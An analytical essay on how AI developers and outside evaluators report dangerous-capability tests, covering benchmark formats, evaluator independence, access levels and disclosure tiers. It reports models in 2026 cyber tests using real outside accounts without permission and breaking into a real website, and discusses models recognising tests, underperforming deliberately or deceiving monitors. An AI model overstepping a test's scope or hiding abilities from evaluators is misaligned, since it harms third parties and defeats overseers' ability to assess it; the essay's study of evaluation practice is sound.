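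One of the six comparisons is unfair, though. Google ran the virology test in the single-answer format, while the expert score that Reed and colleagues added comes from a harder format. They disclose the mismatch in a note under the graph, but the graph still makes the model look further ahead of the experts than it was.

OpenAI's report, another of the three, had a better figure. It gave a human average of 40% for the single-answer format, and both OpenAI and Google had used an early version of the test. Anthropic's figure of 22.1% was for experts in the harder format, so using it instead lowers the human baseline by about 18 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have exceeded 40% too, since every model in OpenAI's graph did, including the older GPT-4o. The example still shows why a copied number needs its conditions attached, since even a chart made by three specialists in reporting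 standards needs a footnote to prevent a misreading.

Even 22.1% is probably higher than a single virologist would have scored on the whole test. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* article points out that the scientists answered questions within their own speciality, and SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions. The models' lead over any one person is therefore likely to be larger than the gap between the published scores.

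### Two models that tied, and then didn't

OpenAI's graph showed o3 and the older o1 both scoring 59% on the virology test, so a reader would have thought that the new generation of model was no better at virology troubleshooting. When SecureBio later tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Some arithmetic shows why the harder format separates models better. Suppose each question contains five statements, and the test-taker has to judge all five correctly to get the point. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with probability

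0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22,

which happens to match the experts' score. To reach 35%, a model needs to be right on 81% of statements, and to reach 44% it needs 85%. A difference of four points in underlying accuracy becomes nine points in the final score. (The real questions may have more or fewer statements, but the effect is the same.)

Scores in the two formats therefore mean different things. In the easier format, o3 scored 59%, about one and a half times the human average of 40%. Its lower score of 44% in the harder format is more impressive because it is twice the human average of 22%.

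Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that scores could no longer rise much. This is possible, but a ceiling of 59% would be strange unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or far too hard. Chance is another possible explanation. With the 350 questions that OpenAI used, a score of 59% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points. If SecureBio gave both models all 322 questions in its final version, its nine-point gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points. A true difference of five or six points in both formats would be reasonably compatible with both results. These estimates assume that the two models' scores are independent, which overstates the uncertainty somewhat because both models answered the same questions.

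The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the questions also changed slightly between the early and final versions and a different organisation ran the test. Readers could have weighed these explanations if each report had included a confidence interval and a question count. This is an argument for Reed and colleagues' position even if their own explanation is wrong.

OpenAI stated that it used the single-answer format, but Reed and colleagues fault it for not explaining how that might affect the results. They concede that SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged a departure from it. OpenAI had also explained its change to ProtocolQA very clearly, so it knew how to report such changes. It has since adopted the harder virology format, which is among the tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report.

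The format probably didn't change OpenAI's overall conclusion, since both o3 and o1 beat the human average in either version. But the easier format concealed the trend, which mattered to OpenAI's assessment. In the same report, the company described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and expected them to cross that threshold soon.

### A private test with no sample question

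Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about its 33 bioweapons questions. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote them, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. In the summer of 2024, three groups took the test: science graduates, people with degrees in the relevant field, and specialists with doctorates. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did so on 18.

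Readers get no idea what a question looked like. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had to write a short summary or a detailed technical answer, or whether the instructions were precise or open-ended. One example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have made most of this clear.

The omission makes the result hard to interpret. Anthropic called 17 out of 33 well below its threshold of concern, but a model exactly as good as a typical expert would be expected to win on about half of the questions. The score is therefore consistent with a model that had already reached expert level. That would be alarming if the questions tested the ability to plan the steps of making a weapon, but much less so if they tested facts that anyone could find in a library.

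Anthropic warned that the scores on this test were unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. This warning is useful, but STREAM also calls for a measure of how far the markers agreed.

### What no company published

Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven unmet criteria: sample questions, detailed descriptions of elicitation, and the conditions that would have changed a company's conclusion. They suggest that the companies left these details out either because they hadn't thought of including them or because of practical obstacles.

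The practical obstacles to publishing **sample questions** would be security and contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and spoil later results. Reed and colleagues answer that a company can redact the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and that publishing one question causes far less contamination than publishing the whole test.

A stronger reply is that several of the tests were already public. Anyone can look up a LAB-Bench or WMDP question, so printing one in a model report would not reveal anything new or contaminate the test. No company printed one, which suggests that they overlooked the idea, at least for the public tests. Including a sample question was therefore an easy improvement too, even though there was no peer to copy it from. The virology test is an intermediate case. It isn't public, and a company would presumably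 need SecureBio's agreement to print a question, but SecureBio had already excluded the material it judged too hazardous.

**Elicitation** is more difficult. OpenAI reported that it had tried various methods "where relevant", including extra training, prompting and different harnesses, and warned that its results were only a lower bound on what the models could do. Anthropic was a little more specific. It refined its prompts by studying failures, gave models search tools for some tests but not for LAB-Bench, and showed Claude ten worked examples before each virology question. Reed and colleagues found both accounts insufficient because they wanted readers to be able to judge whether a more tailored effort would have produced higher scores.

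Companies have reason to be cautious, since attackers and competitors could use a full account. Reed and colleagues recommend STREAM's solution, in which an independent party vouches for whatever the developer withholds. But the sensitive part may be fairly small. It's hard to imagine an attacker or competitor gaining much from knowing the temperature setting or token limit on a multiple-choice test, both of which are in STREAM's reporting criteria.

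The third omission is **falsification**, or what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest to reporting this by publishing a threshold for most of its tests, though it withheld some as sensitive and shared the complete assessment only with outside partners. It didn't publish how the results combined into a decision.

In Anthropic's uplift trial, participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was under the 2.8 limit, but close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger protections. Claude Sonnet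 4, whose users scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group, didn't need them.

Caution seems sensible with only eight to ten people per group. But a reader can't tell where between 1.70 and 2.53 the decision would have changed, or how much the other tests counted. In those tests, Claude Opus 4 passed the expert score in virology, matched or beat humans on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks, though the threshold required all four, and fell well short on the bioweapons questions. With results this mixed, Anthropic could have justified either decision by stressing different tests.

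Companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable while the science is young. They ask only that a company publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would suggest substantially more risk than it expects. The company could still change its mind and explain why. OpenAI already keeps "indicative thresholds" of this kind internally, so it would only need to publish them. Publication has a drawback for companies that fixing the other two omissions doesn't, because critics could hold a company to the conditions it named, possibly in the middle of a launch.

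Reed and colleagues refer to the criterion on sample questions by three different numbers, so each criterion's description is a more reliable way to check these points against the standard than its number.

### Limits of the comparison

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they can't represent the industry. Some companies had published no report for their flagship model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a side-by-side survey, includes one company that gave minimal details and no quantitative results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers the biorisk tests, "or lack thereof", of eight companies. Most of the industry therefore had more to copy than the comparison suggests. Adding more reports to the comparison could have raised best current practice but not lowered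 it.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so it would be unfair to blame the companies for missing criteria that nobody had yet written down. The companies published what they did without prompting from STREAM, which makes it more credible that other developers could do the same.

However, the overlap between the checklist and the reports comes partly from how the checklist was made. McCaslin and colleagues built STREAM around faults in recent reports and changed or dropped sensitive items, so the list was always likely to mix things that some company already published with things that none did. The figure of 16 out of 23 depends on the items they chose, and different experts could have produced a list on which the same three reports scored 10 or 20.

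The people who applied the list had helped write it. They knew better than anyone what each criterion meant, but they also had an interest in the standard looking both achievable and necessary, and that is roughly what they found. Asking the companies to comment was a useful check on errors, but it probably caught only ratings that were too harsh, since a safety team has little reason to complain that a rating is too generous.

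Reed and colleagues don't state how often the two raters agreed before the meeting, although STREAM asks developers for this figure when humans mark a test. Google's report, which had the lowest totals, was also the only one rated by a single person in the first round. The gap between 5 criteria and 11 is probably too wide to be explained by having one rater, but a second would have removed the doubt.

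Five days after first posting the paper, they added a spreadsheet with their reasons for each rating, so that people who had no part in writing STREAM could go through the same three reports and check the count of 16.

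## How developers and outside evaluators could divide the work

A developer can copy a competitor's practice of reporting confidence intervals, but outside organizations held some of the details missing from the 2025 reports. SecureBio knew best which answer format its virology test needed and how experts had scored on it. But each developer described the test differently, and the two that reported a human score gave very different figures.

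There are two main ideas for using outside evaluators' knowledge. Developers could keep writing the report, with evaluators supplying the parts they know best, or evaluators could control and publish their own findings, regardless of what the developer chooses to publish.

### The developer writes and evaluators contribute

The developer makes the release decision, and only its staff have seen all the evidence behind it, including undisclosed internal tests. If the developer also writes the whole report, readers find everything in one place and know who is responsible for any mistakes. STREAM suits this arrangement because it gives credit only for what the model report contains. An outside evaluator that ran a test could tell the developer how it wrote and graded the questions. The developer would publish this alongside the details only it can supply, such as how much the result influenced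 its decision.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described three jobs for outside evaluators. The first is confirmation, or checking the developer's own work. Evaluators may rerun its tests, review its methods, or examine how it got from its results to its conclusion. Rerunning a test is most useful when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. Each kind of check misses something. For example, a reviewer who only reads the design of a test can't find a bug in the code that ran it, and one who only reads documents about safeguards learns how the developer planned them, which may not be how they work.

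The second job is checking robustness, in which evaluators use their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. They may also attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would. The third is supplementation. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help a developer design an internal test without assessing anything. Developers can describe all three as "external testing" in a model report, but someone who helped build a test is badly placed to vouch for it. Developers should therefore say which job each outsider did.

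OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three roles for outsiders. Some run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some are subject experts who try realistic tasks with the model and fill in surveys about how much it helped. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. Few outside groups have the equipment to run this experiment, so OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers. Their comments changed the final experiment. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which is more useful to readers than saying only that experts had reviewed the work.

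The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer controls what evaluators publish. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work after such a review, but readers can't see what an evaluator cut to get approval or whether other reports went unpublished.

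### Evaluators publish their own findings

Brundage and colleagues argue that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. An evaluator that publishes its own findings removes some of that doubt. It can also keep those findings in context, which is why SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate.

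The main standard for this approach is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators, and according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce, a research nonprofit, founded and chairs it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises AEF-1's requirements. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

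SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. It chooses its own methods and writes its own analysis. Developers see a draft and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers when it considers its access too limited to assess something.

SecureBio also has rules to protect its tests. It keeps one set of questions entirely private and checks whether models do noticeably better on the questions it has shared, which would suggest that the shared questions had leaked into training. It gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

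Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An evaluator can be right about a flagship model and still miss a riskier one that the company uses internally, or a change of settings after the test. A well-protected public product is also little comfort if thieves can steal the weights from a poorly protected server. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

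| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
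| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Even fairly small secret training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They considered the top two levels infeasible or very difficult to reach then.

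An evaluator can be free to publish and still be poorly informed. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. So an independent report based on two weeks of ordinary access may be less informative than a developer-approved report based on months of deep access. Which report is more useful depends on what the developer would cut, and readers of an approved report can't find that out.

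### Who can know what

The choice between the two arrangements matters less for individual facts, because usually only one party can know a given fact. The table covers tests in which an outside evaluator took part.

| Information | Who can know it | Must both confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer | Yes, including how the tested version differs from the released one |
| Safeguards | The developer knows which were active, and the evaluator knows which ones got in its way | Yes |
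| Task design | Whoever wrote the test | Only if the developer changed the questions or format |
| Grading | Whoever marked the answers | No |
| Elicitation | Whoever ran the test, and the developer for any extra training | Only if both contributed |
| Access granted | Both | Yes |
| Interpretation | Each party for its own conclusion, and the developer for the release decision | No, but they should publish any disagreement |

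An evaluator that tests a model over the internet normally has to trust the developer about which version it is testing. Versions can differ considerably, as they did for o1-preview. At AAL-2, auditors would build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Until that is routine, the developer and the evaluator should at least report the same version name and test dates.

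The developer and the evaluator should both confirm which safeguards are active during testing, because either could be wrong. A developer may believe it has switched off a filter that is still blocking answers, and the evaluator may mistake the blocked answers for a lack of capability. The evaluator can check its logs for refusals, and the developer can check its own for the settings used.

For task design, SecureBio could write a standard paragraph giving the recommended answer format, the number of questions, and the experts' score and the conditions under which they were tested. Every developer that runs the virology test could then include that paragraph in its report and note any changes it made. This would have prevented most of the confusion over the human scores in 2025 with almost no effort.

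Sometimes the developer can't describe the test. SecureBio doesn't share solutions or scoring information for the private tests it runs for developers. AVERI, an auditing organisation that Brundage leads, has run a pilot with Google. Google staff quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts in that pilot. In such cases, only the evaluator can publish the details of task design and grading.

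Interpretation is the only row where it is better for the developer and the evaluator to give separate answers. A developer may conclude that a model is safe to release with safeguards, while an evaluator who saw only part of the evidence concludes that it can't tell. Readers lose information if the report blends these views into one agreed sentence. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, called on companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's own employees.

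### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

Readers need evaluators to be open in ways similar to what evaluators ask of developers. In 2025 Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which would state who the auditors were, what they covered, which methods and resources they used, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. Most of the evaluation reports the researchers examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the auditors' level of access.

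A disclosure needn't be long. A fictional evaluator might write:

> We tested a pre-release version of the model for nine working days in March, with its safety filters on and then off. We could read its written reasoning but could not examine its internal workings. The developer paid our computing costs but no fee. Its staff read a draft, corrected one date and asked us to remove two passages. We removed one, which described an unreleased product. The removal did not affect our conclusions. In nine days, we could not rule out that a better harness would have raised the scores.

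This covers access, time, funding, the developer's right of review and the redactions. The sentence on funding should include payment in kind. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and every public report it issues discloses which arrangement applied.

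Rules on redactions are the hardest to get right, because a fact can be both confidential and embarrassing. If an evaluator broke a safeguard with a simple trick, the developer has a good security reason to keep the trick secret, but it may also want to hide the failure to avoid embarrassment, which is a bad reason. SecureBio's rule would let the evaluator withhold the method and still report that it broke the safeguard. SecureBio also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

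Contracts can prevent evaluators from making even a short disclosure. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published makes the agreement's own terms confidential. An evaluator who signed it would seem to need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI could veto the report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, but developers could drop this restriction, since it protects no technology.

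Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from model versions that OpenAI has released to the public. Results from unreleased versions need written approval for two years, or longer if they count as trade secrets. This restriction often covers dangerous capability tests, whose results readers most need, because those tests often use helpful-only versions that developers don't normally release.

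### How access limits a report's claims

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It then defines three access levels (ALs), which are easy to confuse with the AALs. The AALs concern confidence in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they could reasonably report |
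|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and basic information | Obvious weaknesses and a rough lower limit on ability |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the probabilities behind each answer, the right to retrain the model on their own data, and a detailed account of the developer's testing methods | A better estimate of what a determined user could extract |
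| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal activity, full internal test reports and direct access to safety filters | Whether hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance might explain a low score |

AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 working days, and AL3 includes more. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than the lowest level includes. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to rely on existing tools, because they rarely have time to build new ones or repeat failed tests.

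Some arithmetic shows why black-box access supports only modest claims. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer, and the model never gives one. If the model's true rate were 1% per attempt, the chance of seeing nothing would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A model that gives the dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts would pass this test about three times out of four, and a popular model may get millions of requests. An evaluator can use the probabilities available at AL2 to calculate how likely a particular short answer was on each attempt, instead of waiting for the model to give it.

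More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to do this could look harmless in evaluations and act otherwise once in use. It argues that evaluators need white-box access to counter this, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) by January 2026. AL3 was therefore still largely a proposal.

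The wording of a conclusion should match the access the evaluator had. An evaluator with AL1 access can fairly write "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of black-box testing," but not "The model lacks this ability." A developer summarizing the work can easily turn the first claim into the second, which is a good reason for evaluators to write their own conclusions, even when the developer writes everything else.

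### Who should build the tests

Government institutes, universities, independent researchers, specialist evaluators and AI companies could all develop the tests, and policy researchers have proposed as many as nine criteria for choosing among them. The most important considerations seem to be who has the knowledge and equipment and, among those who do, who has the least to gain from a favourable result.

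A government institute is the obvious choice for a test that draws on classified knowledge of weapons, since developers may lack the data. Specialists such as SecureBio are well suited to tests of practical laboratory skill. An experiment that involves retraining a large model may have to stay with the developer, which has the strongest interest in a low score. Having outsiders review the method, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is a reasonable solution in that case.

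*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* makes the more radical proposal that third parties run every benchmark whose score appears in a model release. Companies could also hand over their private tests, which the third parties would run on a wider range of models without revealing the questions. This would remove developers' temptation to choose flattering settings, but it would require a great deal of capacity, and developers would still need to test their models themselves during training.

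An organisation that writes a test may have little influence over how others use it. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the work, and the public record doesn't show Kenya running any model or setting the scoring rules. The automated graders were least reliable in Kiswahili, yet the people best able to notice grading errors in that language had no documented control over the grading. Kenya may have agreed to specialise in this way, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, but a report on such an exercise should at least state who did what.

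### Payment and the next invitation

Evaluators who depend on the companies they test have a reason to be lenient. They sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, a conflict of interest that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on evaluators, raises in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many evaluators are also small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so losing one large client could do them serious harm.

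The usual safeguards address the crudest conflicts of interest. OpenAI and SecureBio both rule out payment that depends on results. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds that frontier AI companies shouldn't own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations whose staff they host.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money depend on donors instead. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share funders with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move back and forth between evaluators and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the AEF-1 standard: its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps are weaknesses in a standard about independence,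 though shared funders and old jobs don't prove that any finding was wrong. Most of the gaps would be easy to close. For example, a form that covers current employment could also cover the past two years and any offers under discussion.

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address. Even an unpaid, unaffiliated evaluator may worry that a developer won't invite it back after a harsh report, and no disclosure form can remove that worry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between developers and evaluators as lopsided without uniform rules.

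Several proposals would reduce developers' control over their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Kalkar and colleagues also consider how to separate whoever pays from whoever evaluates. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with their hosts. However, each new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems, and rotation doesn't help if the company picks the replacement. As long as developers can refuse access, the best available protection is probably for each developer to use several evaluators and publish the list, so that readers notice when a critical one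 disappears. A legal duty to accept evaluators would be a stronger protection.

### Scarce evaluators and confidential models

The Frontier Model Forum also objects that few organisations can do this work, particularly because few people combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) describes a meeting at which members of the international network of government institutes said that evaluators have limited money, people and time, and that nobody has settled what they should prioritise.

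The shortage of experts is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Six companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If each of them released four models a year and paid for one AAL-1 audit per release, the 24 audits would cost between $7 million and $14 million in total. The companies could easily afford that, but the same few biosecurity and cybersecurity experts would have to staff most of the audits.

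The shortage of outside experts is a reason for developers to keep writing most of the report. Asking a virologist to describe model versions and sampling settings that the developer already knows would waste the virologist's time. But the shortage doesn't justify giving developers control over the virologist's conclusions, because publishing those takes little extra time.

Developers also worry that outside testing could expose their secrets. Evaluators with grey-box access may be able to infer details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and those who test models for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. A leaked record of successful attacks would help criminals. In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues consider these risks serious but manageable with methods that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading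 rooms and access logs. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix that matches each kind of access to its risks.

Security measures can restrict an evaluator's independence. If evaluators may work only on company laptops, the company may be able to read their notes. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, activity logs and other security measures for embedded assessments, but warn that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine an assessment's credibility. A disclosure should therefore state who could see the evaluators' working notes and who reviewed the final text. When details must stay secret, an outside party can check them and confirm publicly that it has done so.

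### Who answers for the test environment

In the summer of 2026, models went beyond the permitted limits in two sets of outside cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) describes both.

The AI Security Institute was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off filters that block help with cyberattacks. The instructions named the networks the models could attack but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's models. OpenAI's model used real outside accounts and services without permission while trying to complete the exercise. The institute detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour.

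Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to keep its exercise offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that website.

In both cases, the evaluator set up the environment and the developer supplied a model with reduced safeguards, knowing that the evaluator would ask it to carry out attacks. Neither party could have prevented every problem alone, because the evaluator may underestimate a new model and the developer may never see the network settings. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also plans clearer rules on notification. The institute told OpenAI about its incident on 3 August,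 six days after containing it.

These incidents complicate the case for evaluator independence. An evaluator that chooses its own methods also takes on more responsibility for what happens during the test, and a small organisation may not have the security staff for that. A government body with considerable expertise ran one of the two tests, so experience alone does not rule out such incidents.

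STREAM has no criterion for the safety of the test environment. That safety matters more when a model has hacking tools than when it answers written questions about biology. A report on a cyber test should state who set up the environment, whether the model could reach the internet, who monitored it and who could stop it. Readers also need some of this to interpret the score, because a model that can download tools may do better than one that can't.

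### What staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators learn partly by talking to the developer's employees. An AAL-2 audit, for example, includes interviews with staff in several departments. Employees who fear for their jobs will say little, and an honest answer may include confidential information that they have to protect.

The published proposals cover what evaluators may publish in more detail than what developers' employees may tell them. Before the work starts, developers and evaluators could agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss freely and whom employees should ask when they are unsure. They could also publish the list of subjects so that readers know what the evaluator was free to ask about.

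## What can be published, and who vouches for the rest

Evaluators who work closely with a developer learn things that neither can publish, and people disagree about how much they should withhold. Fuller reports let outsiders find errors, as Righetti did in OpenAI's early weapons tests. But publishing some details could help attackers, spoil a test by leaking its answers, or reveal trade secrets. A developer can call all three kinds of detail "sensitive", but each reason justifies withholding different things from different people.

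### Three reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason to withhold details is danger to the public. In ChemBio tests, the danger comes mostly from the questions and answers, which might name a pathogen or give the steps of a procedure. Biosecurity specialists also worry about "attention hazards", meaning that publicity alone might give someone an idea. Neither concern normally applies to the number of questions, the confidence interval or the experts' score. Some details also become much less dangerous with time, such as a trick for getting past a model's safeguards once the developer has fixed the weakness.

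Leaked answers harm the test by contaminating later models' training data. This justifies hiding the questions and answers for as long as anyone uses the test, but not the answer format or the marking method. The questions and answers must also be hidden from developers, because they train the models that will take the test.

MINT Research describes a pilot with Google in which AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and encrypted model weights went in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

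Protecting trade secrets, such as training methods and custom harnesses, is the weakest reason to withhold material from a safety document, because disclosure may hurt the company but a hidden mistake puts everyone else at risk. Trade secrets can still account for most of what is withheld. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth.

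A developer therefore can't use one list of trusted people for all sensitive information. A rival company's biosecurity team might safely read about a pathogen, but it shouldn't see the developer's training methods or the answers to a shared test.

### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is private, for the developer and a few others who need the information to reduce the risk. The forum based the tiers on discussions among experts and its member companies, so the tiers are a fair guide to what developers think they can publish.

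STREAM requests many of the same items:

| Information | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question with dangerous parts removed | Public | Public |
| Overall scores and human baseline | Public | Public, with margins of error |
| Methods for a public benchmark | Public in full | Public |
| Methods for a private benchmark | Outline public, details for trusted networks | Question count, format, answer key's origin and grading public |
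| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Type of actor, route and AI abilities public |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks, though effort and general principles may be public | Methods public, with prompts and settings for full credit |
| Detailed interpretation of results | Trusted networks | Weight of each test, and what would have changed the conclusion, public |
| Data used for extra training | Private | Described publicly for full credit |
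| Specific weakness in a model | Private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Method may stay secret if a third party has it |

The two agree on most of what readers need to interpret a score. The forum even recommended including a redacted sample question, but Reed and colleagues found that three of its members soon published reports without one.

A developer can describe a threat model in enough detail for readers to judge whether a test is relevant without giving anyone a usable plan. STREAM's sample text, for example, describes a small group with undergraduate science training and about $15,000, whose main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. STREAM doesn't request a step-by-step account of the attack, which a fully specified threat model would presumably include.

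Details of elicitation methods are useful to readers of a report, but they can also help attackers. Many of the experts the forum consulted wanted developers to publish their methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. The forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as tool use. STREAM's sample text reports that a red team spent 240 hours developing ways round the fictional model's safeguards, and it counts the techniques without describing any of them. This shows readers how hard the testers tried while telling attackers almost nothing. For full credit, STREAM also requires developers to describe any data they used for extra training, but the forum would keep the specifics of such data private even from trusted networks. A one-line description of the type of data might satisfy both.

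The forum also lets a test's result affect what a developer publishes. For eight of the 18 items, the tier may change if the test reveals something dangerous. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks an ability, because readers will rely on that claim. But when a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may decide to publish little more than the overall risk level.

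Each half of this is sensible, but together they give readers the most detail about the least worrying models. They also let a developer decide what counts as hazardous after seeing whether the result is embarrassing. Developers could avoid much of this problem by listing planned redactions before running a test and explaining any they add later.

### Canada's advice on selective disclosure

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to make exceptions deliberately. The forum, by contrast, widens access only when it is highly confident that doing so is harmless.

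ISED's advice lists three exceptions: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from attacks on a model, and test questions that might leak into training data. Trade secrets are not among them, perhaps because ISED was writing for evaluators in general, many of whom have no product to protect. A developer following this advice would have to justify commercial redactions on other grounds.

ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Before publishing details, evaluators should consider what an attacker could infer from them.

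When evaluators can't share a dataset, ISED recommends that they explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add synthetic examples. Synthetic examples reveal nothing from the real test, but readers can't tell whether they are as difficult as the real questions. STREAM instead requests an actual question and a statement of how typical it is.

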